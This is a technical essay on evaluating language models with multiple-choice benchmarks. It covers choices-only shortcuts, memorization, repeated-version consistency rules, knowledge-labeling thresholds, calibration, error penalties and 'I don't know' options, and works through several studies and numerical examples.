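Chandak and colleagues treat high choices-only accuracy as a fundamental fault of the format and propose free responses instead. Balepur and colleagues (2025) defend at least some of these successes. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC without seeing the questions. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 cases without the question and in 25 of 36 with it,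 so reasoning didn't mainly help models exploit the options.

The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning on ARC by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones or guessed what the question was. Relying on shallow cues was associated with roughly half the odds of a right answer. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in meaning in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it got wrong.

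A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. To check this, Balepur and colleagues planted cues in the options, for example by including the right answer twice, and the models always either mentioned the cue or changed their answer. In more than 90% of cases, GPT-5 could also tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked. The researchers consider the reasoning "soft evidence", which seems right.

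*BenchMarker* builds this distinction into a tool. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and the tool takes a majority vote. It flags an item if the models solve it but infer a different question. In one example, the right answer is a soda can and the distractors are styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. If a model picks the can because it is the only drink, it has used a shortcut, and the tool should flag the item. If it instead infers a question about recycling, it has more or less answered the original question, and the item passes.

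This makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, where the models solved 83% of the items without the question but the tool flagged only 6%. The tool flagged 12% of the items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which probably indicates a bigger problem in MMLU-Pro. If three models guessed evenly and independently, a majority would pick the right option on about 16% of four-option questions and 3% of ten-option ones, so many of the flags on MMLU could be due to chance. The judge that compares the questions is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators 82% of the time.

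A model that seems to infer a question from its options may be remembering it. The same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 current models the options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest model reconstructed about one in four. Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret this as a sign of memorization, but concede that a model might infer a question from distinctive options, which is how the other study explains the same behavior. Accuracy held up on the questions that the models couldn't reconstruct, so memorized items don't explain most of their scores.

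None of these tests shows what a model does when it can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, came closer to showing this with a contrast set, which pairs questions that have the same two options but different correct answers. For example, "the sun" is the correct answer to one question and "the rain" to the other. A model that ignores the question and chooses by the text of the options gets exactly one of the two questions right.

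They built the set from 7,611 commonsense questions by linking two questions whenever the right answer to each closely resembled a distractor of the other. They then chose as many linked pairs as possible without using any question twice, which gave 820 questions. Twelve models kept nearly the same ranking as on the original tests, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 and 0.91. About four of the 66 pairs of models changed places in the first comparison and about three in the second.

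This is good evidence that no model got its rank because of the clues. It is much weaker evidence about individual answers, because the ranking would also be stable if every model gained equally from the clues. The models are old, and the set covers only commonsense questions with two options.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, instead compare accuracy with and without the options, across 27 models and 15 tests. They treat A_FT, the accuracy without options, as the known share and predict the multiple-choice accuracy from it, assuming even guessing among m options. They call any accuracy beyond the prediction exploitation:

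E = (A_MC − 1/m) − A_FT(m − 1)/m,

where A_MC is the measured multiple-choice accuracy. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored well above the prediction. Harder distractors didn't reliably reduce the excess, and for some models increased it.

The medical study allows the same calculation for newer models. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them, so E is 0.573 − 0.382, or about 19 points. Not all of this comes from clues, because a model may recognize an answer that it fails to produce unaided, and some exam questions make little sense without their options.

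A model can overlook an obvious clue in the options, as Gemma 3 27B did on the chemistry question about entropy. It was given all ten options, including the bare 0, which makes the item solvable without the question. It instead calculated the entropy change of the gas as 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest value, 3.2 J/K. The question asked for the total change, which is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A correct answer from the options alone therefore proves that an item can be solved without the question, but the model may have used a different method when it was given the question too.

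### A screening rule and its cost

If a model can work out the correct answer from the options alone, that is a reason to distrust the item as a label of what the model knows. An evaluator can hide the question, show the model under test the options in random order, and set aside every item on which it picks the correct one. Repeating the check with a stronger model helps catch clues that the first model misses.

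Suppose that a fifth of the 1,000 questions contain a decisive clue, and that clues are equally common in questions with known and unknown answers. The trained classifier's score on MMLU implies about this rate. The model then gets 400 answers right from knowledge, 120 from clues, and 120 by guessing on the other 480 questions. Of these 640 correct answers, the 240 from clues and guesses are lucky, or 38%.

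Without the question, the model picks the right option on the 200 items with clues and, by chance, on 200 of the other 800. The evaluator sets aside all 400. If the model's guesses with and without the question are independent, the remaining 600 items contain 240 known answers and 90 lucky hits. Lucky hits are again 27% of the correct answers, as on a test without clues, and the usual formula again correctly gives 40% as the share of items the model knows.

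Setting aside every item the model solves with the question hidden removes 160 of the 400 known facts, half of them only because the model guessed right. If the evaluator sets an item aside only when two models both solve it this way, the loss falls to 100, provided that both find every clue and otherwise guess independently. Real models share some default guesses, so the reduction would be smaller.

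With a single screening model, 310 of the 400 items set aside have correct answers, and the model knows 160 of those. The evaluator should therefore label these items separately or leave them out of the grading, as with answers inferred from a name.

*BenchMarker*'s second condition would retain some known facts by keeping items whose question the models correctly infer from the options. This is reasonable for general facts, such as which resource is renewable, but riskier for facts about a particular subject. A model can't tell from four record labels which singer the question is about, so if it names the singer, it has probably seen the item before.

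Repairing an item, as with the gas stove, keeps it in the test but takes work. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA items, 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had new errors. An evaluator who repairs items this way has to screen them again.

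## Asking the same question several times

A blind guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time, but four in a row are all correct only once in 256 times. An evaluator can therefore put the same question to a model in several versions and label it "known" only if the model gives enough correct answers. This works well against guesses that change from one version to the next, but it doesn't help when the model repeats the same guess every time.

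### The procedure for one question

Before seeing any results, the evaluator decides how many versions of the question to use and how many right answers to require. For the question about the Earth's core, ten versions might consist of the four cyclic orders of the original options, three versions with new distractors and three paraphrases of the question. The evaluator records the text of the option the model chose each time, not its letter, and counts how often it was iron.

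The number of right answers doesn't show which kinds of version the model got wrong. With a threshold of seven out of ten, the question would pass if the model got the four orders and the three paraphrases right but failed every time the distractors changed, which would suggest that it had relied on weak distractors. A safer rule would also require some right answers from each kind of version.

Many evaluators vary only the order of the options. *MMBench* (2023), a test for models that take in images and text, does this with a method called CircularEval. It asks each question once for each cyclic order and gives the point only if the model is right every time. The program can stop at the first wrong answer, which reduces the number of requests. In the running example, if the model guesses independently each time, the 400 known questions take 1,600 requests and the 600 unknown ones about 800,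 for a total of about 2,400 instead of 4,000.

*PEARL* (2026), a test of video understanding, still uses this rule. It asks every question four times, putting the right answer in each position once, and adds "None" entries to questions with only two or three options. A model that ignores the "None" entries and guesses afresh each time would pass a two-option question 6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a question with four real options.

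### The binomial arithmetic

If the model guesses afresh each time and is right with probability g, the chance of at least r right answers in n versions is

P = Σ C(n, j) g^j (1 − g)^(n − j), summed from j = r to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j versions out of n. The chance that all n answers are right is g^n. The last column below shows the cost of each rule on the 400 known questions, assuming that the model gets any one version of them wrong 5% of the time, because of a parsing error or an odd phrasing:

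| Rule | Guess passes, g = 0.25 | Guess passes, g = 0.5 | Known facts lost, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, right | 25% | 50% | 20 |
| Four of four | 0.4% | 6% | 74 |
| Seven or more of ten | 0.35% | 17% | fewer than 1 |
| Ten of ten | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 161 |

Requiring four correct answers out of four accepts about as many blind guesses as requiring at least seven out of ten, but the seven-of-ten rule keeps nearly all the known facts. It does worse when the model can rule out two options, since 17% of those guesses pass. Requiring ten out of ten rejects almost all guesses made anew each time, but it also rejects two fifths of the known facts because the model occasionally slips.

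Strict rules can reject many correct answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, asked three models with 7–8 billion parameters questions about videos, putting each question's options in ten different orders. When a model answered correctly in a given order, it answered wrongly in at least one other order 39% of the time, but its correct answer differed from its most frequent answer over all ten only 9% of the time. Requiring unanimity would therefore reject about four times as many of these correct answers as a plurality vote. The additional rejections must include both guesses and facts the model knew, which can't be told apart from the counts alone.

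*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) scores each question by the proportion of orders in which the model is right, rather than requiring it to be right in all of them. The stated reason is that a model would almost never meet that requirement by chance on questions with many options, so its score would be unfairly low. The proportion is a reasonable measure of average ability, but it still includes lucky guesses. In the running example, it would average 55%, the same as the ordinary accuracy.

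### When the guesses are not independent

The binomial formula treats each answer as a new draw, but a model's guesses at the same question tend to be similar. Suppose the model's chance of guessing right, s, varies between questions and averages g. If the draws on any one question are independent, the chance of guessing right on all n versions is the average of s^n, which lies between g^n and g. It equals g when s is 1 on a quarter of the questions and 0 on the rest, and repeating the question then removes no lucky guesses.

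A letter preference has the opposite effect. A model that always says A when it doesn't know is right in exactly one of the four cyclic orders, so it never passes. For the 600 unknown questions in the running example, the results under four cyclic orders are:

| How the model guesses | Right in all four orders | Same wrong text in all four | Lucky share of "known" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh each time | 2 | 7 | 0.6% |
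| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Same text each time on half the questions, afresh on the rest | 76 | 229 | 16% |
| Same text each time, right on a quarter of the questions | 150 | 450 | 27% |
| Same popular text each time, right on half the questions | 300 | 300 | 43% |

The lucky share is calculated as if the model gets all 400 known questions right in every order. In the fourth row, it is 27%, the same as in an ordinary test, even though the evaluator has collected four times as many answers.

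The wrong answers help to tell these cases apart. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) divides questions into stable-correct, stable-wrong and flipping ones. If a model's stable guesses are right as often as chance, there should be three stable-wrong questions for every lucky stable-correct one. Dividing the stable-wrong count by three gives 2, 76 and 150 in the first, third and fourth rows, which are the true numbers of lucky hits. This is the same correction for guessing, applied only to questions on which the model never changes its answer. Popular answers distort it in the same way, and in the last row it gives 100 instead of 300.

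### Which habit each variation breaks

Each way of changing a question interferes with some sources of luck and leaves others intact:

| Variation | What it can break | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | Preferences for a letter or a place | Preferences for a text, clues in the options |
| Replacing the distractors | Reliance on weak distractors or on an odd one out | A preference for the right answer's own text |
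| Paraphrasing the question | Reliance on a particular wording | Popular answers, clues in the options |
| Sampling the same prompt again | Near-ties between options | Any settled preference |

A model that guesses from the engineer's name will correctly answer the question about the Polish engineer born in Warsaw, however the options are ordered or the question is paraphrased. A model that favors capitals can still answer correctly even when the wrong options are other Polish cities, and only the test with invented people reveals this preference.

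Reordering can also miss knowledge when the letter preference is strong. Ok and colleagues found a real case like the earlier example of the Earth's core. When asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, the small model Phi-3-mini answered A in all four cyclic orders. The four-of-four rule labels this question "not known", although the right answer, heat, had the highest average probability.

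The four cyclic orders are also a small sample of the 24 possible orders. They put every answer text in every position, but each text follows the same neighbor except when it comes first, so a model can choose the same answer in all four and a different one when the evaluator reverses the list.

New distractors and paraphrases need checking before use, because a new distractor may be a second correct answer and a paraphrase may change the question's meaning. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, changed only the answer options to avoid introducing errors.

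### Sampling the same prompt again

Repeating an identical prompt varies only the random draw of tokens. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable token. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0, it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. When Zhu and colleagues repeated 2,952 prompts this way within a run, every repeated answer matched the original. Ten greedy answers to one prompt therefore provide no more evidence than one.

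Low temperatures above zero are only a little better. Suppose a model doesn't know which record company signed a singer but leans towards one of the four options, with probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. At T = 1, it has a 38% chance of picking that option at least seven times out of ten. At T = 0.5, a common setting, the 60% becomes 86%, and the chance of seven or more rises to 96%. If that option happens to be right, the test will almost certainly count the question as "known".

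Hosted models can vary more than open ones. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models MMLU questions in four orders and repeated one of the orders:

| Model | Answer changed on repeating the same order | Answer changed with a different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options changed significantly more answers than repeating the question in the same order. An evaluator who reorders the options for models like these should therefore also repeat one order, to avoid mistaking random variation for a preference for certain letters. Repeats can reveal questions where a model is nearly tied between options, but a stable answer from GPT-6.1 Sol could still be a guess that it makes consistently.

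### Consistency scores

Cavalin and colleagues use repeated questions to score a whole model. A question with A options gets 2 + 6(A − 1) versions, or 26 for five options. Ten of the 26 have five options, some of them shuffled and some with "none of the above" in place of a distractor. The other 16 pair the right answer with a single distractor, with or without "none of the above" as a third option.

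From the results they calculate three quantities. Bare-minimum-consistency accuracy, BMCA(c), is the share of questions on which the model is right in at least a fraction c of the versions. The consistency index, CI, compares the strictest value with the ordinary accuracy a:

CI = 1 − (a − BMCA(1)).

The final score, consistency-rebalanced accuracy or CoRA, is a × CI. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical exams, the results were:

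| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Right in at least 90% of versions | Right in all versions | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BioMedical Llama3 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 0.12 when it had to get every version of a question right, consistent with the paper's statement that even this model drops by at least 0.10. In most cases, the weaker models' accuracy fell far more. MedLlama3 had about the same ordinary accuracy as BioMedical Llama3 but got every version right on little more than half as many questions. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 0.72 to 0.07, on ARC's harder set of school science questions. All of these models are now old.

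The most useful result is that a model that looks strong in a single run can be very unstable. The scores are harder to interpret as measures of how much a model knows, because a model with an independent 5% chance of error on each of the 26 versions of a question would get them all right only 26% of the time. MedLlama3's score nearly doubles, from 0.18 to 0.34, when it is allowed to miss up to a tenth of the versions, so it had only narrowly failed many of the rejected questions.

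CoRA doesn't estimate the share of questions a model knows. In the running example with fresh guesses, the model knows 0.40 of the questions, has an ordinary accuracy of 0.55, and passes every version of about 0.40 of the questions. This gives a CI of 0.85 and a CoRA of 0.47. CI is also higher for models with few right answers to lose, because it subtracts one score from the other. BioMistral has a CI of 0.73 and MedLlama3 has one of 0.44, although they kept similar fractions of their right answers, 29% and 24%. BMCA is more useful for labeling questions, since it comes directly from a pass or fail on each one.

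### Full consistency as evidence of knowledge

According to Cavalin and colleagues, a model that answers every version of a question correctly arguably knows the answer. They calculate that random guessing among five options has a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. To get all ten right reliably, a model would need a success rate above 0.9999 per trial, which they consider a reasonable requirement for knowledge.

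The calculation is correct for independent guesses, but a model that repeats the same guess can also meet the requirement. If a model always chooses Warsaw for Polish names, its success rate is 1 on every question where Warsaw is right and 0 on the others. A success rate of 0.9999 on a single question therefore rules out luck that varies between trials, but not a default guess that happens to be right. *CMMU* (2024), a Chinese test with images and text, makes a similar inference when it credits a model with sufficient knowledge only if the model answers every shifted version of a question correctly.

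Models also repeat wrong answers, which they can't have learned as facts. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. As the models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

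These consistent errors were also harder to detect. A method that measures how much the sampled answers vary detected them at chance level or worse. Probes trained on the models' activations did better, but still worse than on inconsistent errors. Some of the errors are probably misconceptions learned from the training text, not guesses. Either way, a model can be completely consistent without knowing the fact, and on a four-option test a guess it repeats every time has a fair chance of being right.

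Forcing a model's answers to agree can add consistent errors. Across 41 open models, Ok and colleagues paired each order of the options with its reverse and chose the option text with the highest product of its two probabilities. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models agreed with their own earlier output when asked to evaluate it. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This link disappeared within individual models, and agreeing with an earlier answer when evaluating it isn't the same as giving that answer repeatedly, so the study is little help in deciding which answers to trust.

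### Labeling rules and the discarded middle band

Researchers who need to label what a model knows, for training or interpretability work, have chosen very different thresholds. Most of their rules come from free-text questions, where a blind guess is rarely correct.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a method called CASAL to train models to decline questions they can't answer. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and labeled it "known" if at least seven were right and "unknown" if at least seven were wrong. They discarded questions with four, five or six right answers to avoid ambiguous cases, and reported that their results held with other thresholds.

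Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sort facts into four tiers instead. They give the model each question with ten different random sets of worked examples, and take one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 for each set, making 170 answers per question. A fact is HighlyKnown if every greedy answer is right, MaybeKnown if only some are, WeaklyKnown if no greedy answer is right but at least one sample is, and Unknown if all 170 answers are wrong. Of their questions about people, places and works, 24% were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown.

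The tiers predict how accurate the model is after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned it on a natural mix of facts from all four tiers and stopped at the best point, its accuracy on other questions was 98% for HighlyKnown facts, 68% for MaybeKnown, 14% for WeaklyKnown and 2% for Unknown. Using fewer than ten sets of examples made the Unknown tier less reliable, because it then included more questions the model could answer.

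The WeaklyKnown tier is the most doubtful. One of its example questions is what Scott McGrew does for work. The greedy answers included film director and actor, and the right answer, journalist, appeared only among the sampled answers. The researchers reason that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. But journalist is a common occupation. If a model answered "journalist" 1% of the time when asked about someone it knew nothing about, it would have an 80% chance of giving that answer at least once in 160 samples.

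Later papers have changed the thresholds and how the tiers are used. *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes 32 samples and sets the boundaries at 85%, 30% and zero. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, which would discard 40% of the questions if the tiers had their original proportions.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) uses the most lenient rule. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for the code numbers of biomedical terms and credited it with latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 samples at T = 1 was right. By this rule, the model had latent knowledge of 40 of the 379 terms that it had answered wrongly and that the researchers kept out of its training. They also separated out the terms on which at least 10% of the samples were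 right.

One correct answer in 50 attempts is fairly good evidence of knowledge here, because the ontology has over 39,000 terms, each with its own code. Fifty codes drawn at random would include the right one about 0.1% of the time, though a model may favor common codes. In another set of terms, the model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn the terms it had latent knowledge of, compared with 11.4 for the rest. On a four-option test, one correct answer in 50 would be useless as evidence, since 50 blind guesses almost always include a right one.

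The same question can therefore get quite different labels, depending on the rule:

| Right answers among the samples | Yang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unknown | Unknown | No latent knowledge |
| 4% | Unknown | Weakly known | Latent knowledge |
| 20% | Unknown | Weakly known | Latent knowledge |
| 50% | Discarded | Maybe known | Latent knowledge |
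| 80% | Known | Maybe known | Latent knowledge |
| 90% | Known | Highly known | Latent knowledge |

Rules made for free-text answers also give different results on multiple-choice questions. If the model in the running example guessed afresh among four options each time, the four tiers of Gekhman and colleagues would put about 566 of the 600 unknown questions under MaybeKnown, 34 under WeaklyKnown and none under Unknown. Merging the upper three tiers into "known" would then classify every question as known.

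The seven-of-ten rule handles fresh guesses much better, but its result depends on how the model guesses on the 600 questions:

| How the model guesses | "Known" | Discarded | "Not known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh among four options | 2 | 132 | 466 |
| Afresh between two options | 103 | 394 | 103 |
| Same text each time | 150 | 0 | 450 |

The middle band is useful because it includes most of the questions on which the model can rule out two options, but it includes none of the guesses that the model repeats every time. A nearly empty middle band can therefore mean either that the test has cleanly separated known from unknown facts or that the model is repeating its guesses. Before assuming the first, an evaluator should check that the versions of each question differed in more than the random draw and that some had new distractors.

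## Confidence thresholds and the option not to answer

When the model gave option C a probability of 27% on the question about the obscure singer, the evaluator recorded a correct answer. The evaluator could have set a confidence threshold, t, and counted a correct answer only if the model gave it a probability above t. With t at 50%, the answer about the singer wouldn't count. A threshold works only if the model's probabilities reflect how likely its answers are to be correct. The evaluator could also let the model abstain, either by leaving the question blank or by choosing an added option such as "I don't know", but this works only if the model can tell when it is guessing and then declines to answer.

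### Where the probability comes from

For an open model, the evaluator usually rescales the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 100%. This can turn 2% into 40%, so it helps to check the letters' total probability before rescaling and set aside questions where it was low. A preference for certain letters also distorts these probabilities. In the earlier example of the Earth's core, the probability of iron ranged from 24% to 81% depending on the order of the options, so an evaluator should average over the cyclic orders before applying a threshold.

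Hosted models are harder to work with. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested open models and four GPT models on medical exam questions. For the GPT models, they used the short list of likely tokens that OpenAI's API returns. OpenAI doesn't return this list for its reasoning models, so they left those out of part of the study. Some of the GPT results also look unreliable. GPT-4.1 nano scored 45% on one set of clinical questions when it answered directly but 21% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, possibly because the program read the probabilities at a token that wasn't the final answer.

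If token probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can estimate the model's confidence from the share of repeated samples that agree, or prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating. The first method has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

### Checking calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, the evaluator takes questions that won't be used for labels, sorts the model's answers into groups by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Of the answers given with about 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. The evaluator needs only the answer key for this check, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer.

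A common summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |a_b − c_b|,

where group b has n_b of the N answers, accuracy a_b and average confidence c_b. The groups have to be fairly large. With 100 answers in the 70% group, chance alone would often move the accuracy to anywhere between 61% and 79%. The held-out questions should also resemble the ones to be labeled, since a model can be calibrated on school science and overconfident about record labels.

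Stated confidence does badly on this check. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Qwen3.5-9B, the best overall, was right on 50% of the questions it answered and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence must have been about 98%. With confidence that high, a 90% threshold would remove very few answers. The other recent models had ECEs between 0.42 and 0.57.

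Token probabilities often start out better, but further training can worsen them. In the first stage of training, a model does best by matching its probabilities to the frequencies in the text. Later stages often give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Suppose that, on a certain type of question, one option is right 60% of the time and the other three about 13% each. A model that picks options at those rates earns 0.41 points per question on average, while one that always picks the most likely option earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of that option towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. For example, OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report shows that, on part of MMLU, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before this later training and much less closely after it.

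An evaluator should therefore run the check on the exact version of the model that will get the labels. If the model is too confident throughout, a simple fix is to soften all its probabilities with a temperature above 1, chosen to give the best match on the held-out questions. A single temperature can't fix a model that is overconfident about some subjects and underconfident about others.

### Choosing the threshold

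Suppose that the model in the running example is calibrated and that its guesses are right a quarter of the time. Among the answers it gives with confidence p, the accuracy is p, so the earlier formula gives the share of those questions that it knows as (p − 1/4)/(3/4). For m options, the chance that a correct answer with confidence p is lucky works out as

(1 − p) / ((m − 1)p).

With four options, that is 33% at a confidence of 50%, 11% at 75% and 4% at 90%.

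To see what a threshold does to the whole test, suppose the model's confidence in its chosen option is about 28% on 500 of the questions, 40% on 75, 70% on 100 and 95% on 325. It still gets 550 right. The results for four thresholds are:

| Threshold | Right answers kept | Wrong answers above t | Lucky hits kept | Known facts kept | Lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 450 | 150 | 400 | 27% |
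| 35% | 410 | 90 | 30 | 380 | 7% |
| 50% | 380 | 45 | 15 | 365 | 4% |
| 90% | 310 | 15 | 5 | 305 | 2% |

A 50% threshold removes 120 lucky hits and only 20 known facts. Raising it to 90% removes just 10 more lucky hits, along with 60 more known facts.

The evaluator can't tell which correct answers were lucky hits, but can estimate how many there were from the wrong answers, because every row has three wrong answers above the threshold for each lucky hit. This is the correction for guessing, applied only to the answers the model was confident about, and it doesn't require calibration. An evaluator can try several thresholds on held-out questions and divide the number of wrong answers above each by three to see roughly how many lucky hits it would let through.

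The best choice depends on how bad a lucky hit is compared with a lost fact. Let v be the number of known facts the evaluator would give up to get rid of one lucky hit. Among correct answers with confidence p, there are (mp − 1)/(1 − p) known facts for each lucky hit. Discarding them is worthwhile while this ratio is below v, so the threshold should be

t = (1 + v) / (m + v).

If a lucky hit and a lost fact are equally bad, the confidence threshold t is 40% on a four-option test. If one lucky hit is as bad as six lost facts, t is 70%. For t to be 90%, one lucky hit has to be as bad as 26 lost facts. That weighting may be acceptable for collecting clean examples of known facts, but probably not for labeling every question.

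Statisticians have methods for setting such cutoffs with a guarantee. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a paper on abstention in medical question answering, cites several from a family called conformal prediction. Machcha and colleagues used a basic version. They set aside 30% of the questions for calibration and, for each one, subtracted the model's probability for the right option from one. They then found the value that 90% of these scores didn't exceed. If that value is 0.92, say, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 8% on each new question. The right option will be in this set at least 90% of the time if the new questions are like the calibration questions.

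The size of the set then measures the model's confidence. If the model gives iron 95% and no other option more than 3%, the set contains only iron. For the question about the singer, the set contains all four record labels. On the clinical questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 57% correctly and its sets contained 3.3 options on average, while GPT-4.1 answered 76% correctly and its sets averaged 2.4 options.

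However, the guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so the share of one-option sets that are right can fall below 90%. It also applies to correct answers rather than knowledge, so a lucky guess counts as a success.

### Base-rate guesses above the threshold

Every calculation so far has assumed that guesses are right a quarter of the time, and thresholds fail when guesses are right much more often than that. Suppose a test asks where each of 100 obscure engineers with Polish names was born, and offers Poland, Peru, Norway and Vietnam. Ninety of them were born in Poland, and the model knows nothing about them except what their names suggest. It assigns Poland a probability of 90% every time and is right 90 times.

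This model is perfectly calibrated, and all 90 correct answers pass a threshold of 85%. All 90 are lucky in the sense used here, because the model doesn't hold the fact about any of these people. Dividing the ten wrong answers by three would give an estimate of about three lucky answers.

Raising t to 95% would remove these answers, but it would keep those where the base rate is 98% and discard many facts that the model knows. The threshold is unsuitable for this problem, and the earlier test with invented names works better.

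### Error penalties and the confidence they ask for

A threshold can also be put into the scoring rule, so that the model applies it. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points and a blank earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p expects

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L),

so the penalty sets a confidence threshold of t = L/(1 + L).

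The formula score deducts 1/(m − 1) for each wrong answer. Putting that in place of L gives t = 1/m, which is the success rate of a blind guess. The classic penalty therefore makes blind guessing break even and goes no further. Anyone who can rule out even one option should still answer. On a four-option test, the expected points per question are:

| Penalty L | Confidence needed | Blind guess among four | Guess between two |
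|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 1/3 (formula score) | 25% | 0 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −4.00 |

The penalty has to be more than 1 to deter a model from guessing between two remaining options. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The model in the running example would then score 550 − 3 × 450 = −800 if it answered every question, and 400 if it answered only the 400 it knows.

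Most tests use the scoring in the top row, where leaving a question blank never scores higher than guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models make things up, because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that some questions can't be answered by a model of any size, but that a model can avoid errors on them by abstaining.

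An evaluator can also state the penalty in the prompt and use the total score to check whether the model answers accordingly. A negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the attempted answers were right at L = 3, or fewer than nine tenths at L = 9. A model that judged its own confidence correctly and followed the rule would have an expected score of at least zero, since it could leave any question blank. A clearly negative score would therefore mean that stating the penalty hadn't been enough to make the model apply the threshold.

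### When the model can choose "I don't know"

Adding an "I don't know" option seems easier than explaining a penalty. If it works, the model chooses that option instead of guessing and keeps its other answers. To lower the lucky share in the running example from 27% to 5%, the model would have to abstain on 86% of the unknown questions and none of the known ones. Current evidence suggests that models are far from doing this.

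Machcha and colleagues inserted an abstention option at a random place in each question. On the clinical questions, the effect differed greatly between models:

| Model, with step-by-step prompt | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 54% | 1% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 82% | 0% |

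Qwen2.5-7B is the most interesting case because it abstained so often, on 56% of the questions. If it had chosen those questions at random, it would have lost about 56% of its correct answers. It lost 46% of them, so its choices were only slightly better than random. Some of the lost answers were surely lucky guesses, but the questions had between five and six options on average, so by the usual formula such guesses account for only about 12 percentage points of the model's 46% accuracy without the option. Accuracy fell by 21 points with the option, so even if every lucky guess had been removed, the model would also have stopped answering more than a quarter of the questions it knew.

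With four worked examples in the prompt, the same model abstained on 17% of the questions and scored 40%. A label based on its abstentions would therefore depend heavily on what else was in the prompt.

The instructions may also explain why other models abstained so little. The prompt included a statement that only one option was correct and a request to make their best effort to select it.

In another version of the test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini remove the most important clue from each question. Human annotators looked at 49 of these questions and thought that a clinician should abstain on 38. The Qwen models under review abstained on seven, and the annotators agreed with five of those abstentions. The models answered the other 33 questions on which the annotators thought a clinician should abstain.

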